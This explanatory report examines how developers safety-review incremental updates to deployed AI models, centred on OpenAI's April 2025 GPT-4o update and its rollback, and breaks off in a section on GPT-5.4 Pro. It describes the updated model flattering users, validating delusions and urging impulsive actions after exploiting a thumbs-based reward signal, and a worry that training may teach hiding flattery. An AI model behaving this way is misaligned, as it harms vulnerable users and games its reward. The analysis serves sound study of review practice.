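# Safety review of incremental updates to deployed AI models

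## How deployed models change, and what a safety review is

In a safety review, a developer tests an AI model and decides whether it is fit for release. The best-known reviews accompany a flagship launch, when a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google presents a new model as its most capable. But companies also alter models already in use by retraining them, rewriting their standing instructions, changing how long they work on a question, or putting a newer model behind an old name. Such a change is an incremental update if the developer does not present it as a new flagship. These updates are not always trivial. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter its users and feed their doubts and anger. Whether an update is reviewed as closely as a launch depends on what the company tests and,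 less obviously, on what it counts as a change.

### The parts that can change

A chatbot is a system, and the trained model is only one part of it. The model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, set during training. The developer adds a system prompt before the user's message, with standing instructions about tone, rules and format that the user normally does not see. The system may also give the model tools, such as web search or a program that runs code, and a memory of earlier conversations. Safety filters, often smaller models called classifiers, check inputs or outputs and can block them. Some systems have a router, which decides which of several models will answer. Settings control how long a model reasons before it replies and how it picks each next word (called sampling).

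A developer can change any of these without changing the product's name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, a log of changes to ChatGPT, has entries for most of them. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant to write more readable answers with fewer bullet points. The same update kept the model's name but removed one of its tools, a workspace for writing and code called canvas. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt. In October 2025, it changed the router, which had been sending sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to slower reasoning models. OpenAI trained GPT-5 Instant to handle distress better and sent those parts there instead. A person in crisis could therefore get an answer from a different model than before, though ChatGPT would name the model if asked.

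Changing a deployed model's settings can have unintended effects. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking, a reasoning model, spent on a question at its two lower thinking levels, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. The change also mistakenly shortened the "Extended" level, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that level on 4 February. A review process that starts from a list of planned changes would miss this kind of mistake.

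Faults in the surrounding software can have the same effect. OpenAI's *Changelog*, the equivalent log for programmers who call the models from their own software through the API, has an entry dated 25 September 2026 about a bug in image encoding, the step that turns a picture into something the model can process. The bug had been making GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, both released three days before the entry, worse at understanding images. OpenAI advised customers who work with images to rerun their evaluations, which is sound advice in general because a test result describes the system as it was on the day of the test.

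Anthropic makes one of the firmer promises of stability, which is that it will not update the weights or configuration for any given model identifier. But in *Model IDs and versioning*, it also warns that the router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change even when a customer has fixed the version, and that this occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour.

### Retraining and reward signals

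Changing a model's weights means training it further. Developers first train a model on a very large amount of text, which gives it language and general knowledge. They then shape how it behaves and answers through post-training. Most of what users experience as a model's personality comes from this second phase, and a company can repeat it on an existing model far more cheaply than it can build a new one.

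OpenAI's procedure, described in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses from humans or existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training process scores each response and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. The scores come from reward signals, which might separately track whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

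The relative weight of the signals matters as much as which signals are used. Adding a sensible signal can weaken the influence of existing ones, which OpenAI believes is part of what happened in April 2025. Such effects are harder to foresee when an update combines several changes. Between the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI released five major updates to it in ChatGPT, all aimed at personality and helpfulness. Each involved new post-training, and engineers often tested many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model. The combined model then needs its own evaluation, because changes that are harmless separately may be harmful together.

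### Snapshots, aliases and swaps

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that the developer can point at different snapshots over time. Google Cloud's *Model versions* defines auto-updated aliases as names that always point to the latest stable model and switch automatically when a newer one is available. According to Google's Gemini API changelog, the alias gemini-flash-latest moved to a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and then to Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May. A program that called the alias got a different model after each move, without any change to its own code.

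Developers who use a model name containing "latest" can expect the model to change, but other names give no such warning. Since 8 October 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A developer who had picked version 3.7 by number, perhaps after testing it, was using a different model eight weeks after 3.7 came out. Google announced the change in its changelog, so this was not a silent model swap, in which a company replaces the model behind an unchanged product or model name without telling users. That distinction matters less to people who use apps built on Gemini, because they have no reason to read the changelog.

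You can't tell from the form of a model's name whether it is an alias or a fixed snapshot. OpenAI routes the alias gpt-5.6 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of three models in that family. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 looks like an alias but refers to a single snapshot, while the older claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the most recent dated version. Anthropic calls it a common misconception that its undated names follow the newest model.

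OpenAI's chat-latest alias gives programmers the model that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI moved it to a new snapshot on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. The entries record each move but don't describe how the new snapshot behaves differently. In June the alias referred to the latest Instant model in ChatGPT, but by August it referred to the latest model available to Plus and Pro subscribers.

### What happens before release

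Practice varies between companies, but the sequence OpenAI described in May 2025 is a reasonable guide to the usual stages. Once a company has a candidate model, it runs offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality, with no real users involved. Internal experts also talk to the model to catch problems that automated tests miss. OpenAI's staff call these sessions "vibe checks" and are open about relying on judgement and taste.

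Safety evaluations are separate, and some are blocking, meaning that a failure stops the release. At the time, OpenAI's blocking tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company also tested answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. It had begun to measure hallucination (confidently stating made-up information) and deception, but mostly to track progress, so a bad score would not usually stop a release.

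Two further checks depended on how the company classed the model. For "potentially frontier" models, those near the limit of what AI can do, OpenAI tested whether the release could help cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons. For frontier models, and for products that opened up risky new uses, it also ordered red teaming, in which people inside and outside the company attack the system to find its weaknesses. If nobody classes an update as frontier, it can go through the whole process without either check.

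A small A/B test comes last. The company gives the old and new versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares their thumbs up and thumbs down, their preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much they use the product. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the model. But the test mainly measures whether people like the new version, and people can like a model that is bad for them. An A/B test also releases the candidate to real users, so a safety review that finishes during the test is too late for them. In OpenAI's sequence, the safety checks came before the A/B test.

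If problems appear after release, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model, which is called a rollback. This can take time; the GPT-4o rollback took OpenAI about 24 hours. In June 2025, OpenAI also withdrew a snapshot of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, less than a week after deploying it. The snapshot was meant to improve the length of answers, but automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags, the markers that filters attach to possibly harmful material. Even this small change appears to have affected something that the safety systems track.

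Outsiders learn about updates and their safety reviews mainly from the system card, a developer's public report on a model's safety testing. In 2025 OpenAI reserved system cards for "big new launches". One card sometimes covers a second model. When OpenAI released o3-pro, a version of its o3 model that thinks for longer, it referred readers to the o3 card, saying the underlying model was the same. A company can also publish an addendum, which extends an existing card to a later version. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* site, which collects these documents, now has an addendum for an update to GPT-6 Luna, dated 29 October 2026, and another that covers GPT-6.1 Terra under the card for GPT-6 Astra. When there is no card, outsiders cannot tell whether the company skipped the review or tested the model and published nothing.

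### The pace of releases

Developers have to fit these stages between closely spaced releases. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November 2026, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Earlier that year, Google released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). The fourth came less than three weeks after the third. OpenAI's changelog shows a similar pace, with seven general-purpose GPT-6 models released between 3 September and 17 November 2026, not counting specialised versions for fields such as biology and computer security.

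At this rate, a new name is a poor guide to the size of a change. Neon got its own launch, though it scored only one point higher than the previous Gemini model on Artificial Analysis's index of overall ability. The snapshot behind chat-latest changed twice that autumn under the same name.

### Two ways to count reviews

Nobody in charge of a large company can inspect every change, so managers watch numbers instead. A key risk indicator is a number that gives early warning of growing risk. *Developing Key Risk Indicators to Strengthen Enterprise Risk Management* (Beasley, Branson and Hancock, 2010) distinguishes it from a performance indicator, which mostly reports what has already happened. In an example from the guide, which was commissioned by the American business-standards body COSO, a firm that sells on credit can count the debts it wrote off last quarter, or it can watch the finances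 of its 25 largest customers and see trouble before anyone fails to pay. For an AI developer, the number of updates it had to withdraw resembles the write-offs. The share of updates released without a review comes earlier in the chain of causes, so tracking it leaves time to act.

Beasley and colleagues recommended that managers decide in advance what level of an indicator will trigger action. They also cautioned that everyone who collects the data must share the same definitions. For safety reviews the definition that matters most is the review scope, the rule that says which changes must be reviewed before release. Two different shares follow from it. The review-completion rate looks only at changes inside the scope:

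$$\text{review-completion rate} = \frac{\text{changes in scope whose required review finished before release}}{\text{all changes in scope}}$$

Review coverage looks at everything that affects behaviour, whether the rule mentions it or not:

$$\text{review coverage} = \frac{\text{behaviour-affecting changes with a safety review before release}}{\text{all behaviour-affecting changes}}$$

Suppose a company makes 20 changes in a quarter that affect how its models behave. Four are new flagship models, which it reviews in full before release. It does not review the other 16 changes.

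- If only flagships count as launches that need review, the completion rate is 4/4, or 100%, and coverage is 4/20, or 20%.
- If all 20 changes count, the completion rate is 4/20, or 20%, and coverage is still 20%.

The company did the same testing in both cases. If its board had asked for a warning whenever the completion rate fell below 95%, the narrow rule would never have triggered one. A manager under pressure could also raise the rate by narrowing the rule's scope. Coverage is harder to manipulate this way but also harder to measure, because its denominator has to include every change that affected behaviour, even a thinking-time setting that someone lowered by accident.

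## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. Sycophancy means agreeing with, flattering or validating users at the expense of the truth or of their own interests. OpenAI had tested the updated model before release and most of the results were good, but its review missed the problem.

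OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, within days and a much longer one on 2 May. In November, the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) added much that OpenAI had left out. The newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymously.

### From candidate to rollback

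Signs of trouble appeared before the update. In March 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. At the time, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation material, but not for signs of distress or self-harm in conversations.

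For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They wanted to improve its science, its coding and vaguer qualities such as intuition. They gave the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety to some users in an A/B test. A version that staff came to call HH was the clear winner. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. The return rate had by then become an important measure for Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, who oversaw the update.

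HH also had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt off, that it was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI described this stage differently. It wrote on 2 May that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing, though some testers felt the model was slightly off and were more concerned about its tone and style. It acknowledged that staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. The two accounts are compatible if the Slack discussion never became a formal test finding, but that would be a weakness in the process. OpenAI's general description of its process also puts the A/B test last, while the reporters put the vibe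 check after it. If the reporters are right, some users were talking to HH before the team in charge of its tone had given an opinion.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. In its release note, the company mentioned better timing in saving memories, better problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes" to how the model responded. Altman posted that the update had improved both intelligence and personality. By Saturday, he had conceded that the model "glazes too much" (slang for flattering people) and had promised a fix, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

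Users were meanwhile posting examples. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Others were more worrying. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects user reports, including one from a person who told ChatGPT they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Outsiders cannot check each report, but OpenAI accepted the general pattern.

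OpenAI watched the early data for two days and decided on Sunday that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt. Willison (2025), a software developer, compared leaked copies of the old and new prompts. OpenAI had originally told the model to match the user's "vibe", but now told it to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, at first blamed the original prompt. OpenAI later confirmed that the old wording was not the cause, and that the new prompt was a stopgap until it could replace the model. According to Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Decoder, a new prompt would not be enough because once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and instructions can't simply switch it off.

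The Sunday-night patch was also an incremental update, and it went to a very large number of people. OpenAI did not describe any testing of it in either post.

On Monday 28 April the ChatGPT teams met in an improvised war room, and OpenAI began the full rollback. It took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. Free users got the older model back overnight, and paying users got it back later on Tuesday. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) put the episode at about three and a half days, but for a paying user who received HH on the Thursday it could have been nearly five. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI has not published how many of them used HH.

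### How the training went wrong

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, improvements to memory, and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not disclosed what the primary signal measures.

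A small example with invented numbers makes the mechanism easier to follow. Suppose that training gives each answer a score made of two parts:

$$\text{score} = (1-w)\,P + w\,T$$

Here $P$ is the primary signal's rating of the answer, $T$ is the rating based on thumbs, and $w$ is the share of the score that comes from thumbs. The model can give a frank answer ($P = 0.8$, $T = 0.5$) or a flattering one ($P = 0.6$, $T = 0.9$). The engineers are considering two changes. The first gives thumbs a 30% share of the score ($w = 0.3$). The second improves memory, which lets the model better tailor its flattery to the user and raises the flattering answer's $T$ to 1.0.

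| Changes made | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Thumbs signal only | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Better memory only | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.72 |

The frank answer scores higher when an engineer tests each change separately, but the flattering answer scores higher when both changes are applied, so training then pushes the model towards flattery. The thumbs signal alone had already cut the frank answer's lead from 0.20 to 0.02, but only someone measuring flattery would have noticed.

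Memory's role in the sycophancy is partly conjecture. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, expected memory to matter because a model that remembers a user can better predict what that user wants to hear.

Thumbs ratings would favour agreement because the person rating the answer also asked the question, often about their own plans or beliefs. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, quoted a remark in which John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that sycophancy probably comes from this overlap. Lambert guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict thumbs ratings and that GPT-4o had easily exploited it. Lambert argued that when several rewards are available, reinforcement learning optimises whichever is simplest. Ryan Lowe, a former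 OpenAI researcher, thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky, since nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

This diagnosis is plausible but uncertain. OpenAI wrote that each change "may have played a part". The teams that Hill and Valentino-DeVries described were more definite and concluded that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. It is also unclear how new the thumbs signal was. Readers of the 2 May post, including Lowe and Willison, took it to mean that OpenAI was using thumbs this way for the first time. But a few days earlier, OpenAI had written, as if it were normal practice, that it taught its models with signals such as thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI could test the cause by retraining the model several times, leaving out a different change each time, but it has reported no such experiment.

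### What each stage of the review found

HH went through most of the stages that OpenAI uses for a new model.

| Stage | What it tested | Result for HH | Could it stop the release? | Why it missed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality | Generally good, including on behaviour | OpenAI named no score that would | No set of questions measured sycophancy |
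| Safety evaluations | Mostly help for malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Among the best of the candidates | Yes | Most of the tests assumed a user with bad intentions |
| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe harm, such as cyberattacks; deliberate attacks on the system | OpenAI reported none | OpenAI required them only for some models | They look for other dangers |
| Vibe checks | How the model feels to experienced staff | Slightly off | Not in practice | They caught something, and OpenAI overrode them |
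| A/B test | Thumbs, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked HH and came back more | It counted in favour of release | People tend to like flattery |

A failed safety evaluation could have blocked HH, but most of the evaluations focused on users who intended harm. With HH, the person at risk was often the user, who might only be asking for an opinion. OpenAI hasn't explained why its tests on suicide and health revealed nothing. One possible reason is that the problem builds up over many messages. In August 2025 the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, but it has not published how long its test conversations were in April.

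More seriously, the A/B test was not independent of the training, because OpenAI had trained HH partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. A good result showed that the training had achieved its aim, but not whether the aim was a good one. The other measures had a similar bias, because a person who enjoys flattery will also prefer the flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison and may well use the model again the next day.

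OpenAI already had some reason to be wary of heavy use. It had worked with MIT researchers to analyse a survey of more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and follow 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The people with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it most. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. But the findings were online in March, a month before OpenAI chose a model partly because people returned to it more often. Safety researchers had also suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that some colleagues found the study too small and loosely designed, and that OpenAI did not act on the suggestion until months later.

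### A missing test and an overruled warning

Two things went wrong in the review, and fixing one would not have fixed the other.

OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy. This is hard to excuse, because the company's own Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic, and its rival Anthropic had built a sycophancy evaluation in 2022. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made any of this work part of its release process. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, credited the company for admitting this plainly and hoped it would now test for every goal in the Model Spec.

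The other failure was in how OpenAI decided to release the update. It knew that some of its expert testers had doubts, and it considered whether those doubts alone justified holding back an update with good scores. It released HH because users in the A/B test liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

A sycophancy test would not necessarily have stopped HH, because OpenAI could have recorded a bad score without acting on it, as it usually did then for hallucination and deception. But OpenAI could have held HH back without such a test if it had given more weight to the testers' doubts. Giving those doubts too little weight was therefore the more general failure. A new test covers sycophancy, but nobody will have a test for the next unexpected problem, and a tester's unease may again be the only warning.

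Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the metrics over the vibe checks. Mowshowitz would give the expert testers a veto. If they agree that a model feels wrong, the company would have to persuade them otherwise before launching it. At a minimum, he thought, nobody should launch a model until they know why it feels wrong.

Lambert was more sympathetic to OpenAI. New models often seem a little strange, and it can be very hard to work out why. Lambert estimated that the company had roughly a hundred or more signals to check, nearly all of them good, and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. This explains the decision better than it justifies it, because HH was a routine improvement to a model that already worked, and a week's delay to find out what was bothering the testers would have done OpenAI little harm. Mowshowitz's weaker rule seems about right for updates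 of this kind. It requires only that somebody look into the testers' complaint before release, even if the complaint turns out to be wrong.

It is still unclear who decided to launch the update, as OpenAI wrote only that "we" did. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 how the approval process had worked and who was accountable for authorising the release. OpenAI's two posts answer neither question.

### The version that came back

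OpenAI told users that they were back on an earlier version of GPT-4o "with more balanced behavior". It had released this version, which staff called GG, in late March. GG was probably more balanced than HH, but there is good reason to think it was sycophantic too. In a post that BGR reproduced, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic and annoying. HH was the latest of those updates and, as Hill and Valentino-DeVries pointed out, GG was the one before it. According to the reporters, OpenAI did not go back any further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

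The problem may predate GG. Altman received the strange emails in March, and OpenAI didn't release GG until March 27, so many of them were probably about earlier versions.

A rollback works well when the latest update introduced the fault, but badly when the fault has grown over several updates, because the previous version already has some of it. Going further back means losing every improvement made since, so the longer the fault has gone unnoticed, the more reluctant the company will be to do it. A rollback also gives the impression that the incident is over. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, Adler asked whether the rollback had solved the problem and what a sycophancy test would have shown if OpenAI had run one.

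GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August 2025, when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5. The new model was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. In October, psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models. They found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but still could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

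### Established facts and alleged harms

OpenAI has acknowledged that HH validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that such behaviour can raise safety concerns. It has not accepted that HH, or GPT-4o in general, caused any particular injury or death.

The reporters Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and they cover a much longer period than the few days HH was deployed.

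The best known of the lawsuits concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that Raine's parents blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its tendency towards sycophancy. Their son's exchanges with ChatGPT began in September 2024, so most or all of them took place before HH came out, and the case is about GPT-4o as a whole. OpenAI answered in court that ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts years before he used it.

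In February 2026 a California court ordered that twelve cases against OpenAI proceed together (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thinking. Five of the eight cases in the motion for coordination are wrongful-death claims, for people aged 16 to 48, according to *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), a legal blog post that warns that the motion is a partisan account. The court's order does not decide whether the claims are true.

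Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They claim that the company engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and pointed to its parental controls and protections for teenagers, as Platformer reported in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The story of HH doesn't establish intent, which is central to the states' claim.

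### Error or intent

Some well-regarded people in AI told Lambert they thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and withdrew the update only because users complained. Lambert disagreed and called the flattery a simple error of training and evaluation. People who train model behaviour at several companies had told Lambert that they were not thinking at all about keeping users hooked.

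Later reporting complicates this defence, because the rate at which users returned was one of the measures on which HH won. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said that the company tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. She and the people Lambert spoke to may be sincere, since a company can end up with a flattering model without anyone wanting one. If it chooses from many candidates the model that people return to most, it will tend to choose a flattering one whenever flattery brings people back.

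The pressure continued after the rollback. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### What OpenAI promised

In its first post OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight, to steer the model away from sycophancy through training and system prompts, and to let people choose among several default personalities. The commitments of 2 May were more specific about reviews. OpenAI undertook to:

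- approve a model's behaviour explicitly for each launch, and treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block it, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good
- add sycophancy evaluations to the deployment process
- give spot checks and interactive testing more weight in the final decision
- offer an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers try a model before launch
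- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec
- announce updates to ChatGPT's models, "subtle" or not, and explain their known limitations
- make the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a larger part of its safety work.

Critics welcomed much of this, and Willison compared the second post to a good report on a service outage. Their main complaint was that the promises addressed sycophancy better than its causes. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI had not promised to stop using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward. The first post's emphasis on long-term satisfaction only replaces one measure of what users like with another, though flattery may be less effective at raising a slower measure. Mowshowitz also objected that OpenAI tests for particular problems it already knows about, and proposed testing for everything in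 the Model Spec. OpenAI answered that it had extensive tests in areas such as privacy and disallowed content, and was working on the rest. It conceded that its evaluations would never catch everything and that it would still learn about some problems from real use.

Another risk is that telling a model not to be sycophantic may instead teach it to avoid sycophancy only when it would be obvious, as Adler told Goldman (2025) in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*. Sanmi Koyejo, who leads a Stanford group on trustworthy AI, told Goldman that a full solution would need substantial changes to how companies develop and train models. If they are right, a model could pass a simple sycophancy test and still flatter people in ways the test doesn't cover.

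Georgetown Law raised the problem of verification. By the end of July 2025, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to check them. Outsiders can check OpenAI's promises to announce updates and list their limitations by reading the release notes, but they cannot see whether a tester's doubts have ever stopped a launch.

OpenAI also wrote that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch". The sentence that follows is only about telling users of subtle changes, and does not promise to review every change as thoroughly as a flagship model. The commitment to explicitly approve behaviour for "each launch" is stronger, but its scope depends on what OpenAI counts as a launch. OpenAI described HH as a launch, but does not say in the post whether the Sunday-night change to the system prompt was also one.

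## Which updates since 2025 have a published safety review

In spring 2025, OpenAI published safety documents only for its biggest launches. By autumn 2026, it was also publishing them for many smaller releases, usually on the day of release. Anthropic and Google have also documented some of their point releases (versions numbered with a decimal, such as 5.1), though Google has sometimes published late. Documents for updates often cover less than those for flagship models. No document in the table below was written solely for a change to a system prompt, a router or a thinking-time setting.

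The table includes only what is public. A company may have reviewed an update without publishing the review, and it can publish scores weeks after release without saying when it ran the tests.

| Release | Kind of change | Safety document | Days after release | What the document covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | New version, labelled experimental | Model card, mid-April | About 21 | A short summary of safety testing |
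| GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | New model for programmers | No system card; scores on a web page from 14 May | 30 | Standard safety tests |
| Claude Opus 4.1, 5 August 2025 | Upgrade of Opus 4 | Addendum | 0 | Many of the usual tests, though Anthropic's policy did not require them |
| GPT-5 default model, 3 October 2025 | Retraining | Addendum, 27 October | 24 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, images, hallucination; no severe-risk tests |
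| GPT-5.1, 12 November 2025 | New versions of two models | Addendum | 0 | "Baseline" safety scores |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Same model with more computing per question | None of its own | – | The GPT-5.4 Thinking card covers the underlying model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, 6 August 2026 | New versions under the same names | Separate card | 0 | Most of the usual tests, including severe risks; no section on alignment |
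| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 22 September 2026 | Cheaper models in a new family | Appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card | 0 | Results for the two models |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna, 7 October 2026 | Update | Separate document | 0 | Harmful content, jailbreaks, health, hallucination, alignment |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, October 2026 | Point release | Addendum, 26 October | Not stated | Similar, plus tests of the model's actions when it uses tools |
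| GPT-6 Luna, 29 October 2026 | Second update in a month | Addendum | 0 | Luna only |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Point release, shelved | None | – | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, 17 November 2026 | Point release | Full system card | 0 | Severe risks, internal use, alignment |

### Late documents in 2025

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 ten days before the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025). A month later, OpenAI opened a web page of safety scores that included GPT-4.1. The scores show that OpenAI tested the model, but they don't establish that it finished testing before release.

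Being "not a frontier model" is a reasonable ground for skipping tests of severe harm, such as help with biological weapons, if a stronger model has already passed them, but it doesn't justify skipping everything else. The GPT-4o update was no more capable than OpenAI's best models, and its faults had nothing to do with new capabilities.

Google gave a different reason for publishing late. In *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), TechCrunch asked why Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card, Google's name for a system card. Tulsee Doshi, who led the Gemini product, answered that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already done safety testing and red teaming. If so, the review came before the release and only the document was late, but the public was already using the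 model and had no model card to check Google's claim against.

Anthropic published its addendum for Claude Opus 4.1 on release day. The addendum explained that Anthropic's policy did not require a full round of severe-risk testing, because Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" than the last model tested. Anthropic ran many of the tests anyway. Publishing this reasoning is more useful than saying nothing, because it lets outsiders dispute it.

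The update that OpenAI took longest to document was a safety change. On 3 October 2025, it updated GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts, and estimated that the update led to 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards. It published the safety scores on 27 October in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

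For the addendum, OpenAI ran the same tests on the 15 August and 3 October versions. A language model checked whether each answer broke OpenAI's policies, and the score is the share of answers that did not. Two of the tests were new. The score rose from 0.507 to 0.976 on the one covering unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and from 0.273 to 0.926 on the one covering conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

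The August version therefore gave unacceptable answers to nearly three in four of the mental health prompts, and OpenAI had no such score when it launched that version. These figures overstate how often the model failed real users, because OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. The August model had been through a flagship review, with a full system card, but that review had no test for one of the model's worst weaknesses.

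Most other scores improved as well. Of the 13 categories of disallowed content, only extremism had a lower score, which fell from 0.933 to 0.925. But the hallucination rate on SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short factual questions, rose slightly, from 49% to 52%. The addendum gives no margins of error, so these small declines in performance may be noise. OpenAI also included no tests of severe risk and did not say when it tested the October version. People had been using that version for more than three weeks before anyone outside OpenAI could see its scores.

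The following month, OpenAI stated more explicitly that a point release gets a safety review before it goes out. In the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), published on the day of release, the company wrote that the two new tests now belonged to the baseline evaluations in its "pre-deployment safety review". The addendum also suggests how this review differed from a flagship model's, since OpenAI described the document as an update of baseline scores and referred readers to the GPT-5 card for most of its safety measures.

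### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

On 5 March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro, a slower and much more expensive version for difficult work. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published the same day, covers only GPT-5.4 Thinking.

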